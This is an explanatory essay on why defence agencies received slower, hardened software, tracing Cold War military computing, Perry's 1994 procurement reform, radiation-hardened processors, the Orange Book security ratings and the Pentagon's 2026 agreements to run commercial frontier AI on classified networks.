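# Why defence agencies once received slower, hardened software, and what changed when frontier AI came from private firms

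## What defence agencies need from computers, and who supplies them

Defence agencies (armed forces, defence ministries and intelligence services) use much of the same software as businesses, but they have often received it later and sometimes in a different form. Microsoft's office programs, such as Word and Excel, illustrate one reason for this.

In an ordinary office, programs update themselves. Microsoft, for example, puts a complete new version on the internet, and by default each computer detects, downloads and installs it. Customers on the fastest schedule usually get new features at least once a month, and generally receive two or three releases a month, including security fixes.

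The same programs cannot do this in a classified facility, a site whose computers hold government secrets, because its network has no connection to the internet. Under Microsoft's instructions for such networks, an administrator downloads the update to a separate machine with internet access (about 10 gigabytes each time, since the download includes every language) and exports a file that describes it. The administrator then copies both to the isolated network, imports the file, runs a script that points the management software to a local folder, and restarts a service. Only then can the update go out to people's computers. Until a release in 2020, Microsoft's management software could not deliver these updates to a disconnected network at all.

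The copying can also be slow. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which provides networks to the US military, acknowledged that moving data between unclassified and classified systems had often meant burning CDs by hand, a method nicknamed "sneaker-net" (DISA, 2025). The agency had just won approval for software development teams to use a faster route, a controlled electronic gateway.

The program is the same in both places, but somebody has to repeat the whole procedure for every release the facility wants, so a busy administrator has good reason to skip a few.

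### The agencies

Most of the documented history concerns the US Department of Defense, often called the Pentagon after its headquarters. It has 3 million military and civilian workers, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. The department has had two names since September 2025, when President Trump signed an order allowing officials to use "Department of War" in letters, public statements and other documents that do not have the force of statute. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025) summarises the order. The House of Representatives voted to make the new name law, according to AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). Congressional negotiators dropped the provision from the compromise defence bill in December, according to Williams (2026), *Congress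 Rejects Trump’s Department of War Rebrand*. The legal name is therefore still Department of Defense, though press releases and officials often use "Department of War".

Some American intelligence agencies belong to the department, including the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, but the Central Intelligence Agency is separate. Other countries divide the work similarly. Britain has a Ministry of Defence and a separate signals intelligence agency, GCHQ.

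All these users have secrets to keep, and many need hardened machines that can survive heat, shock or an enemy's attack. They also need software that someone can change fast, a need that is easy to overlook in peacetime. In *Compiling Advantage*, Ellen Lord (who used to run the Pentagon's purchasing) and Patt take most of their evidence for this need from the war in Ukraine. By their figures, the efficiency rate of Excalibur, a precision artillery shell, fell from 70 per cent when Ukraine first fired it to 6 per cent six weeks later, because Russian forces had adapted their electronic warfare. Ukrainian drone units with their own programmers reached about 50 per cent, while units that had to send their requests back to a manufacturer struggled to reach 20. Units with programmers may well have had other advantages, so software probably does not explain the whole gap, but the Excalibur figures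 alone show how quickly a fixed design can lose its value.

*Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes a second Ukrainian case. Two volunteer engineers wrote a program that helps soldiers find camouflaged targets, and an army unit was using it within weeks. Pentagon software routinely takes years. The comparison is a little unfair, because two people serving one unit in wartime do not have to fit their work into a worldwide organisation. Even so, the case makes it hard to argue that military software is slow by nature.

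### Separate networks for separate secrets

The United States has three levels of classified information, according to the German broadcaster DW: confidential, secret and top secret. The level depends on the harm a leak could do. Information is secret if its disclosure could reasonably cause serious damage to national security, and top secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. Information outside these three levels is unclassified, though much of it is still sensitive, such as personnel files and supply orders.

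The main networks are also divided by classification. DISA's *Network Services* lists NIPRNet for sensitive but unclassified data, SIPRNet for secret data and JWICS for top secret data. NIPRNet users can reach the public internet through a guarded gateway, but SIPRNet and JWICS have no such connection. Engineers call this isolation an "air gap", which Electronic Design (2023) defines as a physical separation from unsecured networks such as the internet. These three are only the best-known networks. CSIS cites a US Cyber Command count of 15,000 classified and unclassified network environments across the department.

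Separating classified networks from the internet is meant to keep attackers out and to stop secrets from leaking through theft or error. The classified networks are also separate from each other, because someone cleared to read secret files may not be cleared to read top secret ones. Under the rules, CSIS explains, sending data into the department's networks is much easier than moving it from them to the commercial internet. Secret data may not leave government networks, though some contractors run networks that may hold it under the department's supervision.

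All this was less of a burden when software came on disks, which work as well inside a classified building as outside it. The software industry has since come to assume a permanent connection. A program that relies on a remote machine for updates, licence checks or computing does not work properly inside a classified network.

Cloud computing is the clearest example. A cloud customer rents computers in a company's data centres and uses them over a network, instead of buying and maintaining its own. The company replaces old equipment and installs new software, so the customer always has the current version. An agency that wants the same service for secret data needs data centre machines with no link to the company's ordinary cloud, so the company must maintain a second cloud and keep it up to date.

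The Pentagon grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold, using a scale of "Impact Levels". Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Level 7 a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

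### The suppliers

Traditional defence contractors, such as Lockheed Martin, build what governments specify and sell mainly to them. Lord and Patt report that a new block of software for Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter can take years to plan, test and deliver. They blame early decisions that made the aircraft's systems depend closely on one another for the sake of performance.

Commercial software and cloud firms such as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google and Oracle develop products for everyone and also sell them to defence agencies. A defence ministry is one of their many customers, so it has less say over what they build.

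AI companies are the newest suppliers. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and SpaceX owns Grok. The boundaries between the groups are loose. Google rents out cloud computing and also develops Gemini, one of the leading AI models. Palantir, a data analysis firm that has worked for defence agencies for years, builds other companies' models into its own products, and Claude was in use on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit. (The name comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video.)

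In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, the chip designer NVIDIA and the startup Reflection. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, divided them into companies that keep their models private, companies that release theirs for free, and infrastructure companies that own the data centres. The list includes no traditional weapons makers, nor does it include Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration.

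Agencies also make some of their own software. Before 2025, Pentagon staff had what James Mazol, a senior research official, called "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. Mazol estimated that about 80,000 people in the department were then using generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

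### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Because it is general-purpose, the same model can summarise a report, write a program or translate an intercepted message, whereas the early Maven software could only find things in pictures.

Programmers write out the rules for conventional software, but a modern AI model learns most of what it can do from data. The model's core is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out more or less random. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far each output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For image recognition, the examples are pictures that people have labelled, and Project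 Maven at one time had 400 people who only labelled pictures. Language models first learn by predicting what comes next in huge quantities of text.

A model's abilities depend heavily on those examples. A former official who worked on Maven told CSIS that a model trained on good desert images did worse over snow.

Once a model is trained, its weights stay fixed, and the computer uses them to calculate an answer each time somebody asks a question, a process called inference. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which few organisations can afford. A single answer costs very little by comparison, but the total cost mounts when millions of people ask questions all day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that the department did not have the computing capacity for AI in everything, and wanted smaller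 models where they were good enough, to cut the cost of inference.

A model's weights are a large file, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the company that trained it. Most leading AI companies keep their weights secret and let customers send in questions over the internet. An agency with secret data cannot use that arrangement, so either the company has to place a copy of the weights on machines inside the classified network, or the agency has to pick a model whose weights are free to download, as Reflection's are meant to be. Either way, the agency is in roughly the same position as the administrator with the office programs, because its copy stays the same until somebody brings in the next one.

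### Two claims about the supply of technology

People who write about defence technology often claim that defence agencies used to get slower, hardened versions of what businesses could buy. Good evidence supports the claim about slowness. Lord and Patt argue that the Pentagon still approves software one fixed version at a time, and that officials may examine a version for months or even years, by which time it may be out of date. CSIS gives the example of TensorFlow, a free toolkit for building AI. A programmer at a company can download it and start work, but permission to install it on a Pentagon network may take months and would probably not cover later updates.

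The claim does not fit every case. The F-35's software has no civilian edition, so it cannot lag behind one. In the early decades of computing, the armed forces were often ahead of business. Hardening is also only one cause of delay (the time between a product's commercial release and its arrival with a defence user), since the copy of Word in the classified facility is late even though it has not been hardened.

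A second claim is that frontier AI ended this pattern but made governments dependent on a few firms. The evidence is recent, and much of it comes from officials promoting their own programme. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models. Mazol said that by September 2026, 1.7 million people had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. Even if many of the others tried it only once, adoption was very fast for a department where approving a single piece of software can take a year.

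But the old pattern has not disappeared. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the site only at the end of August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) calls this a "long-anticipated integration". *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT first went through months of security testing and was approved for unclassified work. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the products as special versions, which sounds rather like the old arrangement. The May announcement gave no date for the models' arrival on classified networks, and in September Mazol still described their spread to the secret and top secret networks as yet to come.

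Michael said in May that it is "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and the Pentagon says it wants to avoid being locked in to any supplier. Having eight suppliers is safer than having one, because if a company withdraws, the department can turn to another, provided that the other's model does the job and is already running on the right network. But all eight are private American companies, so the Pentagon still relies on industry, and an allied government that used them would be relying on foreign industry.

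## How the military went from leading customer to minor customer

In the 1950s, American computer companies relied on the government for money and orders. The government provided about three-quarters of the computer field's funding before 1960, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Its main motive was the Cold War. The field was so small that an Army laboratory could list every electronic computer in use in the country. Federal agencies and their contractors used a large share of those machines, and a business could seldom buy anything better than what the government was already paying for.

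### Air defence, code-breaking and missiles

SAGE, short for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was a network of computers for tracking Soviet bombers. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the Air Force wanted to combine radar reports from across North America into a single picture, fast enough for officers to act on it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) already had part of what the Air Force needed, a computer called Whirlwind. It had begun as a flight simulator for the Navy, but its estimated cost had climbed from $875,000 to almost $3 million, and the Navy's research office was planning to cut its yearly budget by more than three-quarters. George Valley, an MIT physicist, persuaded the Air Force to help fund it.

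Whirlwind needed a memory that could keep up with aircraft in flight, so its engineers developed one that stored data in small magnetic cores. Five years after its introduction, core memory had replaced every other type of computer memory.

IBM built 56 computers for SAGE and earned more than $500 million from them. By IBM's account, the project brought in 80 per cent of the company's computing revenue between 1952 and 1955. The National Research Council puts SAGE's total cost at $8 billion to $12 billion and counts 23 centres, each with two computers so that one could take over from the other. (IBM's own history gives 27 centres.) But the network was already out of date when the Air Force finished it in 1963, because the main Soviet threat had shifted from bombers to intercontinental missiles.

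The code-breakers who later formed the National Security Agency (NSA) had a harder time finding suppliers. Snyder (1977), in *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry*, recalls that several firms refused their contracts after the Second World War. The work required security clearances, and a machine that only code-breakers could use did not look profitable. So a group of naval officers set up their own company, Engineering Research Associates, in 1946.

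That summer the Navy also sent an officer, James Pendergrass, to a series of lectures on the design of general-purpose computers. Until then the code-breakers had mostly ordered a separate machine for each problem, and sometimes the problem had disappeared by the time the machine was ready. Pendergrass came back convinced that one programmable computer could do many of these jobs, and wrote sample programs to prove it. The new company delivered such a computer, ATLAS, in December 1950. It had 2,700 vacuum tubes and cost nearly $1 million, according to an internal NSA history. The company built only one unit of the commercial version because it was already preparing to sell the more powerful ATLAS II as the UNIVAC 1103.

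Some of the agency's projects failed. In the mid-1950s it was receiving 37 tons of intercepted material a month, and it spent more than $3 million on NOMAD, a computer that could not cope with the volume. HARVEST, which IBM built for the agency, ran from 1962 to 1976 but cost more and worked more slowly than planned. From the mid-1960s the agency also bought ordinary commercial computers and wrote special software for them. By 1968 it had more than 100 computers covering five acres, probably the largest collection of advanced machines in the world, but some were models that any large company could order.

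The third case is the Minuteman II nuclear missile, whose guidance computer used integrated circuits. An integrated circuit, or chip, is several electronic components built on one piece of material, usually silicon, rather than made separately and wired together. In 1962 Texas Instruments won a contract to design custom chips for the missile. (The Computer History Museum gives the number of designs as 13 in one place and 22 in another.) Each missile held more than 2,000 of the company's chips, according to the DeGolyer Library's *Defense Technology*.

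Chips were then so expensive that few other customers wanted them. The computer for the Apollo moon missions used about 200,000, at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers*. By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single consumer, according to the museum. That year Minuteman's guidance contractor bought $16 million worth of chips, according to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965). This was about a fifth of the industry's shipments.

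The state led in chips mainly as a customer, whereas it had also paid for much of the invention in computers. According to McCarten's *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, the Army and the Air Force each backed a different scheme for shrinking electronics in the 1950s, and neither succeeded. Texas Instruments developed the integrated circuit without government support at first. But McCarten, a critic of Pentagon research, accepts that the military helped the young industry by buying 70 per cent of the early chips. Robert Noyce, an executive at the chipmaker Fairchild, saw a larger role for research money. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, he estimated that an initial $2 million from the government led to about $100 million of research spending, much of it by companies. Both credit the military as a buyer, and Noyce stressed that the armed forces gave suppliers a waiting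 market.

### How the direction reversed

Writers on defence technology call the movement of military technology into civilian use "spin-off". IBM, for example, drew on SAGE for Sabre, the reservation system it built for American Airlines. The organisation that wrote SAGE's software had also trained more than 10,000 employees in computing by 1963, and 6,000 of them had left for other businesses. It did not try to stop them, because it saw training programmers for the country as part of its job.

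"Spin-on" is the reverse, in which the armed forces adopt technology that companies developed for civilian customers. The NSA did this when it bought commercial computers in the 1960s, and by the mid-1980s its standard desktop machine was the IBM PC XT, which businesses also used.

The chip market shows how quickly the balance between government and commercial buyers could change. History of Computer Communications gives yearly figures, starting when the federal government was the only buyer.

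| Year | Federal share of integrated circuit sales | Federal purchases ($ million) | Everyone else's purchases ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 |

Government purchases grew almost thirtyfold in these years, but everyone else's grew faster. The federal figures probably include the space programme, so the military's own share was somewhat lower. Electronics World put it at about 65 per cent for 1964.

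By 1988 the armed forces bought only 3 per cent of the semiconductor industry's output, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Costello's Action Plan* (1988). That figure counts chips, whereas the table counts dollars, and military chips were expensive. If the Pentagon paid three times the commercial price, 3 per cent of the chips would account for about 8 per cent of the industry's revenue. Even with that share, the Pentagon could no longer decide what the industry made.

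Research money followed a similar course. Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s and still paid for about 35 per cent in 1963, the National Research Council found. After that the share fell, although the dollar amount kept rising for a while. Across the American economy, the federal government was the main funder of research for much of the twentieth century, but industry was spending more by the start of the twenty-first, according to *Federal Funding for Academic Research*. The government is still the main funder of university research.

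The turning point for computers came in the early 1960s, when airlines, banks and manufacturers began to buy them in large numbers. IBM's System/360, which went on sale in 1964, made them a normal part of business. IBM could now afford its own research centre, and hired the centre's director from the Navy's research office. Commercial suppliers could also spread the cost of a new design over far more customers than the Pentagon had units to equip, and they had to keep improving the design to keep those customers.

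### An attempt to regain the lead

The Pentagon tried again to advance chip technology with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme. William Perry, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, promised in 1980 that the programme would help the United States "maintain a commanding lead in semiconductor technology". By the late 1980s, according to McCarten, it was behind schedule and on course to cost nearly $1 billion, three times the original estimate. Five of its six contractors had produced chips specialised for military use, and only one had produced a chip flexible enough for wide commercial sale.

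McCarten was arguing against giving the Pentagon a larger part in chip research, so this is a hostile account. It is also a little unfair to blame a military programme for making military chips. But Perry's promise was about the country's lead in semiconductors as a whole, which by then depended on factories that could make good chips cheaply. McCarten thought Pentagon officials, who cared much more about performance than price, could not teach companies to do this. McCarten thought it better to revive the commercial industry and adapt its products for the armed forces, which amounts to a policy of spin-on.

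Perry came to a similar conclusion. In 1985 and 1986 the President's Blue Ribbon Commission on Defense Management, appointed by Reagan, examined the Pentagon's purchasing after scandals over overpriced spare parts. David Packard, a founder of the computer company Hewlett-Packard, led the commission, and Perry directed its work on acquisition, the Pentagon's word for developing and buying equipment. The commission's *A Formula for Action* (1986) put the time needed for a major weapon at ten to fifteen years. The commission judged that the United States had a technological lead of about five years and lost it in the time it took to get new technology from the laboratory to the troops.

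The commission traced the delay through each stage of a programme. First the armed services listed the features they wanted, often without knowing what each would cost, and the list tended to grow. Officials turned it into specifications that ran to thousands of pages. Companies could then suggest improvements within the specifications, but had little chance of winning if they proposed something simpler. The contract often went to the most optimistic bidder. The programme's manager then had to satisfy many officials who were each responsible for one rule but not for the result, and had to ask Congress for money again every year. Delay also caused more delay, because people planning for an enemy fifteen years in the future assumed the worst and asked for still more features.

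These delays were avoidable. The commission cited a comparison in which four large commercial projects, including the System/360 and the Boeing 767 airliner, took about half as long as military projects of similar complexity. But it also found that some military programmes, including the original Minuteman, had moved just as fast after the government exempted them from the usual procedures. This is fairly good evidence that weapons are not inherently slow to develop, though programmes that get such exemptions also tend to have powerful backers.

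Microchips were the commission's main example of what to change. Perry said the Pentagon spent $2 billion a year on them and paid three to ten times as much as commercial buyers did for equivalent parts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Criticizes Military Procurement*. The commission blamed extra testing, paperwork and small production runs. Buying to military specifications also took so long that the chips were typically three to five years behind commercial ones. The specifications had once meant better quality, but industrial customers had since begun to demand the same standard. Perry thought the Pentagon usually no longer had a reason to insist on special designs, although a few uses, such as chips that must resist radiation, still required them.

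The commission therefore wanted to reverse the burden of proof. If a commercial product existed, a manager would need permission to buy the military version.

Little changed at first. In 1988 Robert Costello, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, reported that the separation between defence and commercial production was "nearly absolute". Even companies that served both markets kept their production lines separate. Defence contractors had to keep a second set of accounts and follow thousands of detailed specifications, many of them obsolete by the time officials issued them. *Will Commercial Specifications Meet Our Future Air Power Needs?* (McNally, 1997) describes two Motorola plants in Phoenix, Arizona, a commercial plant that was among the best in the world and a defence plant that was obsolete.

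### Perry's order of 1994

Perry became defence secretary in 1994 and could finally give the order himself. The Pentagon then had about 30,000 military specifications and standards, some of them for everyday goods. An Army recipe for cookies ran to more than a dozen pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement*. McNally writes that one manufacturer had to set up a separate assembly line to make white gloves for the military at $32 a pair, while selling nearly identical gloves to the public for $20.

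On 29 June 1994 Perry directed the armed services to choose a performance specification first for new systems and major upgrades. Such a specification states what a product must do and how the buyer will check it, and leaves the method to the manufacturer. If that was not practicable, officials were to use an industry standard. They could use a military specification only as a last resort, with a waiver approved by a senior official. Perry said the order turned the old system "upside down", since that system had required permission to depart from military specifications.

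In the same year, Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, which widened the definition of a commercial product and directed agencies to prefer such products. It also excused sellers from some paperwork, including detailed cost data. This mattered because a company that could meet a specification might still refuse to show its accounts to government auditors.

Perry expected the change to save $700 million a year on electronics alone. Industry executives were more cautious because many other regulations remained in force. Officials also might not follow the order, since they had kept using military specifications despite a three-year-old policy of preferring commercial ones.

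This time they did respond. According to McNally, the number of military specifications and standards for periodic maintenance of the C-130 transport aircraft fell from 200 to 5, and a new guided bomb programme used none. By 1996 the Pentagon was claiming savings of more than $2 billion. McNally calls the evidence for that figure anecdotal and notes that other reforms were also under way, so the order's share of the savings is unknown.

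Some fields changed less. The Milstar communications satellites kept 43 of their 110 military specifications and standards, many more than the other Air Force programmes on McNally's list. Nobody could replace a failed chip in orbit, which probably made the programme's managers unwilling to experiment. One satellite programme is weak evidence about military space as a whole, but it is consistent with Perry's acknowledgement that some requirements had no commercial equivalent.

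Custom software was another exception. The Pentagon required programmers to write it in Ada, a language developed for military use. Because Ada had a military standard number, some people assumed that Perry had abolished this rule. Two senior officials corrected them in a memorandum of 26 August 1994, which Bassman (1994) posted in an online discussion. The Pentagon would buy commercial software whenever it met the need, but any software the Pentagon had to develop for itself still had to be in Ada. Officials could comply with Perry's order by citing one of Ada's civilian standard numbers. A contractor who wanted to use another language had to show that it would cost less over the software's whole life.

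The officials required Ada because it had features that suited safety-critical systems and programs that must respond instantly, and because they believed it made software cheaper to maintain. But most commercial companies worked in other languages, so the rule kept part of the military's programming separate from the industry that Perry wanted to draw on.

Weapons software also remained slow, whatever programming language it used, because its schedule depended on the weapon's. It typically took 13 to 15 years to go from concept to use, according to the Defense Science Board's *Acquiring Defense Software Commercially* (1994). The board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, said it could find no reliable data showing that commercial practice was more cost-effective. It was reluctant to rely on figures suggesting that commercial projects took around 15 per cent less time and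 about 40 per cent less work than government projects of the same size. It credited the Pentagon's methods with producing very dependable software where a failure could kill people, such as aircraft flight controls. It listed the risk of being locked into one company's product among the weaknesses of commercial buying.

### Officers who thought the ban went too far

William McNally was an Air Force lieutenant colonel who had taught at the Pentagon's college for acquisition managers. He supported Perry's aim but called the way the services carried it out "overzealous". Perry had allowed waivers, but the unwritten rule in the Army was that a programme with military specifications would not be approved. Some managers got round this by copying a specification's text into the contract without its label. Others included specifications "for guidance only", which left companies unsure what they had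 to do.

On the technical side, he worried that commercial parts might fail in combat. Engineers on the F-22 fighter feared that commercial circuit boards would need special insulation against heat, cold and vibration, which could add weight and cost. Test results might have settled such questions, but some manufacturers threatened to sue if anyone published them. One government organisation tested commercial power converters but dropped its plan to publish the results online.

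The services had also cancelled standards before anyone had written replacements. An aerospace trade association complained that some of these standards defined as many as a third of the parts on most aircraft, including civilian ones. Industry itself was using these supposedly backward military standards.

McNally's evidence is much better on how officials behaved than on how equipment performed. He drew partly on his own conversations with managers, and he does not describe a weapon that failed because of Perry's order. He acknowledges that many commercial electronic parts did well in the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997, though, few systems built under the new policy had reached the field, so its supporters could not show that it was safe either. The only measures McNally knew of were the number of specifications removed and the money officials expected to save. He wanted the Pentagon to compare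 the parts' reliability and lifetime cost, which would have tested the policy properly.

### Did outsourcing weaken the government?

A more recent criticism is that the Pentagon gave up too much of its own expertise. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) trace its reliance on AI companies to a shift that began by the end of the 1970s and sped up over the next two decades. In their account, the government handed more technology development to private firms and lost much of its ability to build weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. Officials expected competition to make innovation faster and cheaper, but after the Cold War defence budgets fell, contractors merged into a few dominant companies, and costs did not come down.

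In 1986 the Packard Commission described the Pentagon's acquisition staff as undertrained, underpaid and inexperienced compared with their counterparts in industry. Only half of the contract specialists had a college degree, and about two-thirds had not completed their compulsory training. Yet the commission wanted to cut the number of acquisition staff substantially because it believed a simpler system would need fewer people. Two years later Packard told senators that a cut of about 20 per cent would improve the work. In 1994 the Defense Science Board found that contractors did about 70 per cent of the Pentagon's information technology work. It also found that the department was short of qualified software staff at every level, including people who could judge what contractors delivered.

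But this shortage predated Perry's order, so the order cannot have caused it. Low pay was at least partly to blame, since the commission had found that private industry was luring away the best trainees. The government had also never built most of its own technology. IBM made the SAGE computers, and the code-breakers bought ATLAS from a private company, though one founded by naval officers. Even if the Pentagon had kept every specialist it employed in 1970, the commercial market would still have outgrown it.

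The argument is stronger when applied to the government's skill as a buyer. In the early years, agencies had staff who understood computers at least as well as the suppliers did. The National Bureau of Standards chose contractors for other departments and supervised their work, and when one supplier fell behind, the Bureau built its own computer. Army code-breakers designed their own machine, ABNER. In 1946 Pendergrass was writing programs for a kind of computer that nobody had yet finished, so the Navy had a good idea of what it needed before it placed the order.

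## How hardening made military computers different

Some of the differences between military and commercial computers were deliberate. Perry's 1994 order still allowed special designs where no commercial product would do, and many of these were hardened, meaning modified to withstand harsh conditions or attack. The term covers three kinds of work. Chip designers make processors that survive radiation, heat and shock. Programmers write operating systems (the software that controls a computer and runs its other programs) with secrecy rules built in. Administrators take ordinary computers, lock their settings and connect them only to an isolated network. A machine can have any one of these protections without the others, so a processor that works reliably in orbit may be no harder to hack than a laptop.

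### Radiation, heat and shock

In orbit, fast charged particles constantly pass through a computer. A particle that crosses a chip leaves a trail of electric charge, and if enough charge collects in the wrong place, a stored 1 becomes a 0 or a 0 becomes a 1. Engineers call this a single-event upset. It usually does no lasting damage, but it leaves the computer with a wrong value, which might be one dot in a photograph or part of an instruction. Over the years, radiation also wears out the transistors. Missiles and some other weapons need protection from radiation too, because a nuclear explosion gives off an intense burst of it.

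Shielding stops only some of the particles, so designers also change the circuits. Many commercial chips use a very small component to hold a value between ticks of the chip's clock. BAE Systems (2001), a maker of space processors, warned in a briefing that such techniques make chips denser and faster but also easier for particles to upset. Hardened circuits hold their values more firmly, but they take up more room and usually switch more slowly.

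This redesign takes years, so the commercial original is old by the time the hardened version is ready. BAE's RAD750, a spacecraft processor, is a hardened version of IBM's PowerPC 750, a 1997 desktop chip. In May 2002 the RAD750 ran at 133 megahertz (133 million clock ticks a second), according to Rhea (2002), in *BAE Systems moves into third generation rad-hard processors*. BAE expected to charge about $200,000 a board, the same as for the previous model, and quoted 10 to 12 months for delivery. That month Intel was selling the Pentium 4, a desktop chip that ran at 2,530 megahertz and cost $637 each in orders of a thousand.

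The desktop chip's clock was 19 times as fast. The $200,000 price was for a complete circuit board, while the $637 was for a bare chip. But even a whole desktop computer cost perhaps $2,000, about a hundredth as much as the space version.

Hardening explains only part of the gap in speed. By BAE Systems' figures, the commercial PowerPC 750 ran at 266 megahertz, twice the speed of the hardened version. The Pentium 4 was almost ten times faster than the commercial PowerPC 750, mostly because it was a newer design. The high price was probably due in large part to low production volume, since BAE had orders for only 40 computers for 18 spacecraft.

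The spacecraft builders may still have thought the RAD750 a bargain, because it was ten times as fast as the previous model for about the same money and ran the same software. Some buyers had to accept an even older design. Honeywell sold a competing processor based on the PowerPC 603e, the generation before the 750. Rhea cites Michael Fleming, president of DSP Architectures, who considered Honeywell's processor not quite as robust as the 750 in general but better at resisting radiation in weapons and in orbits through the Van Allen belts, where the Earth's magnetic field traps charged particles.

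Getting a commercial design for free did not spare the government this work. In December 1998 Intel gave the Department of Energy a free licence to use its Pentium design for space and defence chips, according to JPL's *NASA to Have Access to Radiation-Hardened Pentium Chip* (1998). The Pentium was already five years old. Sandia Labs, a government laboratory, still had to redesign and manufacture the chip, and it described itself as the only national laboratory equipped to try.

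When a part has so few buyers, its manufacturer may also stop making it, even if the armed forces need it. *Microprocessor Hardened to Survive in Space* (Pohlenz, 2011) reported that the Air Force backed a project to secure a supply of RAD750s under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government pay to keep essential production going. BAE Systems (2025) was still offering the chip 23 years after Rhea's article, at up to 200 megahertz.

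Heat and shock need more ordinary remedies. Ordinary chips are usually rated for about 0 to 70 °C. According to Guru3D's *NASA Perseverance rover 200 MHZ CPU costs $200K*, the RAD750 computer in NASA's Perseverance rover can work from −55 to +125 °C and withstand up to 10,000 gray of radiation. About 5 gray is enough to kill most people. Manufacturers get a wider temperature range by choosing different materials and testing parts at the extremes. They protect against shock by fixing circuit boards firmly in place and avoiding moving parts such as fans and spinning disks. These measures add weight and cost, but they need not make the computer much slower.

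### Rules that users cannot switch off

Until the 1960s, an agency could protect a classified computer by locking it in a vault and running one job at a time. Time-sharing then let many people use one machine at once from separate terminals. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, whose flights were mostly unclassified but included a few secret missions that used the same aircraft and crews. By 1970 the command wanted a single computer system for all its flights that even staff without security clearances could use. A panel of experts reported that year that nobody yet knew how to make such a system secure.

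Researchers developed mandatory access control to solve this problem. On an ordinary computer, a file's owner decides who else may read it, but under mandatory access control the system decides. It labels every file and running program with a level, such as "unclassified" or "secret". A program may read files only at its own level or below, and it may not write to files below its own level.

The rule on reading stops someone with a secret clearance from opening a top secret file. The rule on writing protects users from being tricked. Suppose an officer cleared for secret files runs a program that looks harmless but quietly tries to copy those files to an unclassified folder. The program can read the files because the officer can, but the system blocks it from writing the copy. Smith (2001), in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, considers this protection against "Trojan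 horse" programs more important than preventing accidental leaks.

The rules were hard to enforce because programs can communicate without writing to a file. A program handling secret data could fill the disk to signal a 1 and empty it to signal a 0, while an unclassified program monitored the free space. Engineers call this a covert channel. They could not remove every one, because programs on the same machine have to share some resources, and closing the channels often slowed the system down for everybody.

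Buyers also could not tell a safe system from a leaky one by looking at it. Defence officials called these computers "felony boxes" because setting up one that leaked carried serious legal penalties.

### The Orange Book

At first the Air Force and other agencies paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s Steve Walker, a Pentagon official, changed the approach so that commercial computer companies would build security into their ordinary products and the government would test and grade them. The Pentagon opened a centre for this inside the NSA in 1981, later called the National Computer Security Center. In August 1983 the centre published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. The programme was an attempt at spin-on a decade before Perry's order.

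The table follows the class descriptions in the National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991). The last column adds up Lipner's yearly figures and counts some products more than once because companies submitted new versions.

| Class | What a system needed beyond the class below | Evaluations passed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing (for systems that failed to reach a higher class) | – |
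| C1 | Users can protect their files from one another | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins and a record of security-related actions | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control | 28 |
| B2 | A formal security model, mandatory control over everything in the system, and treatment of covert channels | 6 |
| B3 | A security core that checks every access and is small enough to analyse | 5 |
| A1 | No new features, but a mathematical analysis of whether the design obeys the security model | 4 |

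A rating reflected both the features a system had and how confident the evaluators were that those features worked. Confidence was harder to establish because nobody can test every possible use of a large program, so evaluators relied on evidence about how people had made it. The National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991) describes two identical products. Staff with top secret clearances wrote one in a guarded building and documented every step, while people without clearances wrote the other in an ordinary office. The second would probably get a much lower rating, even though it is not necessarily less secure.

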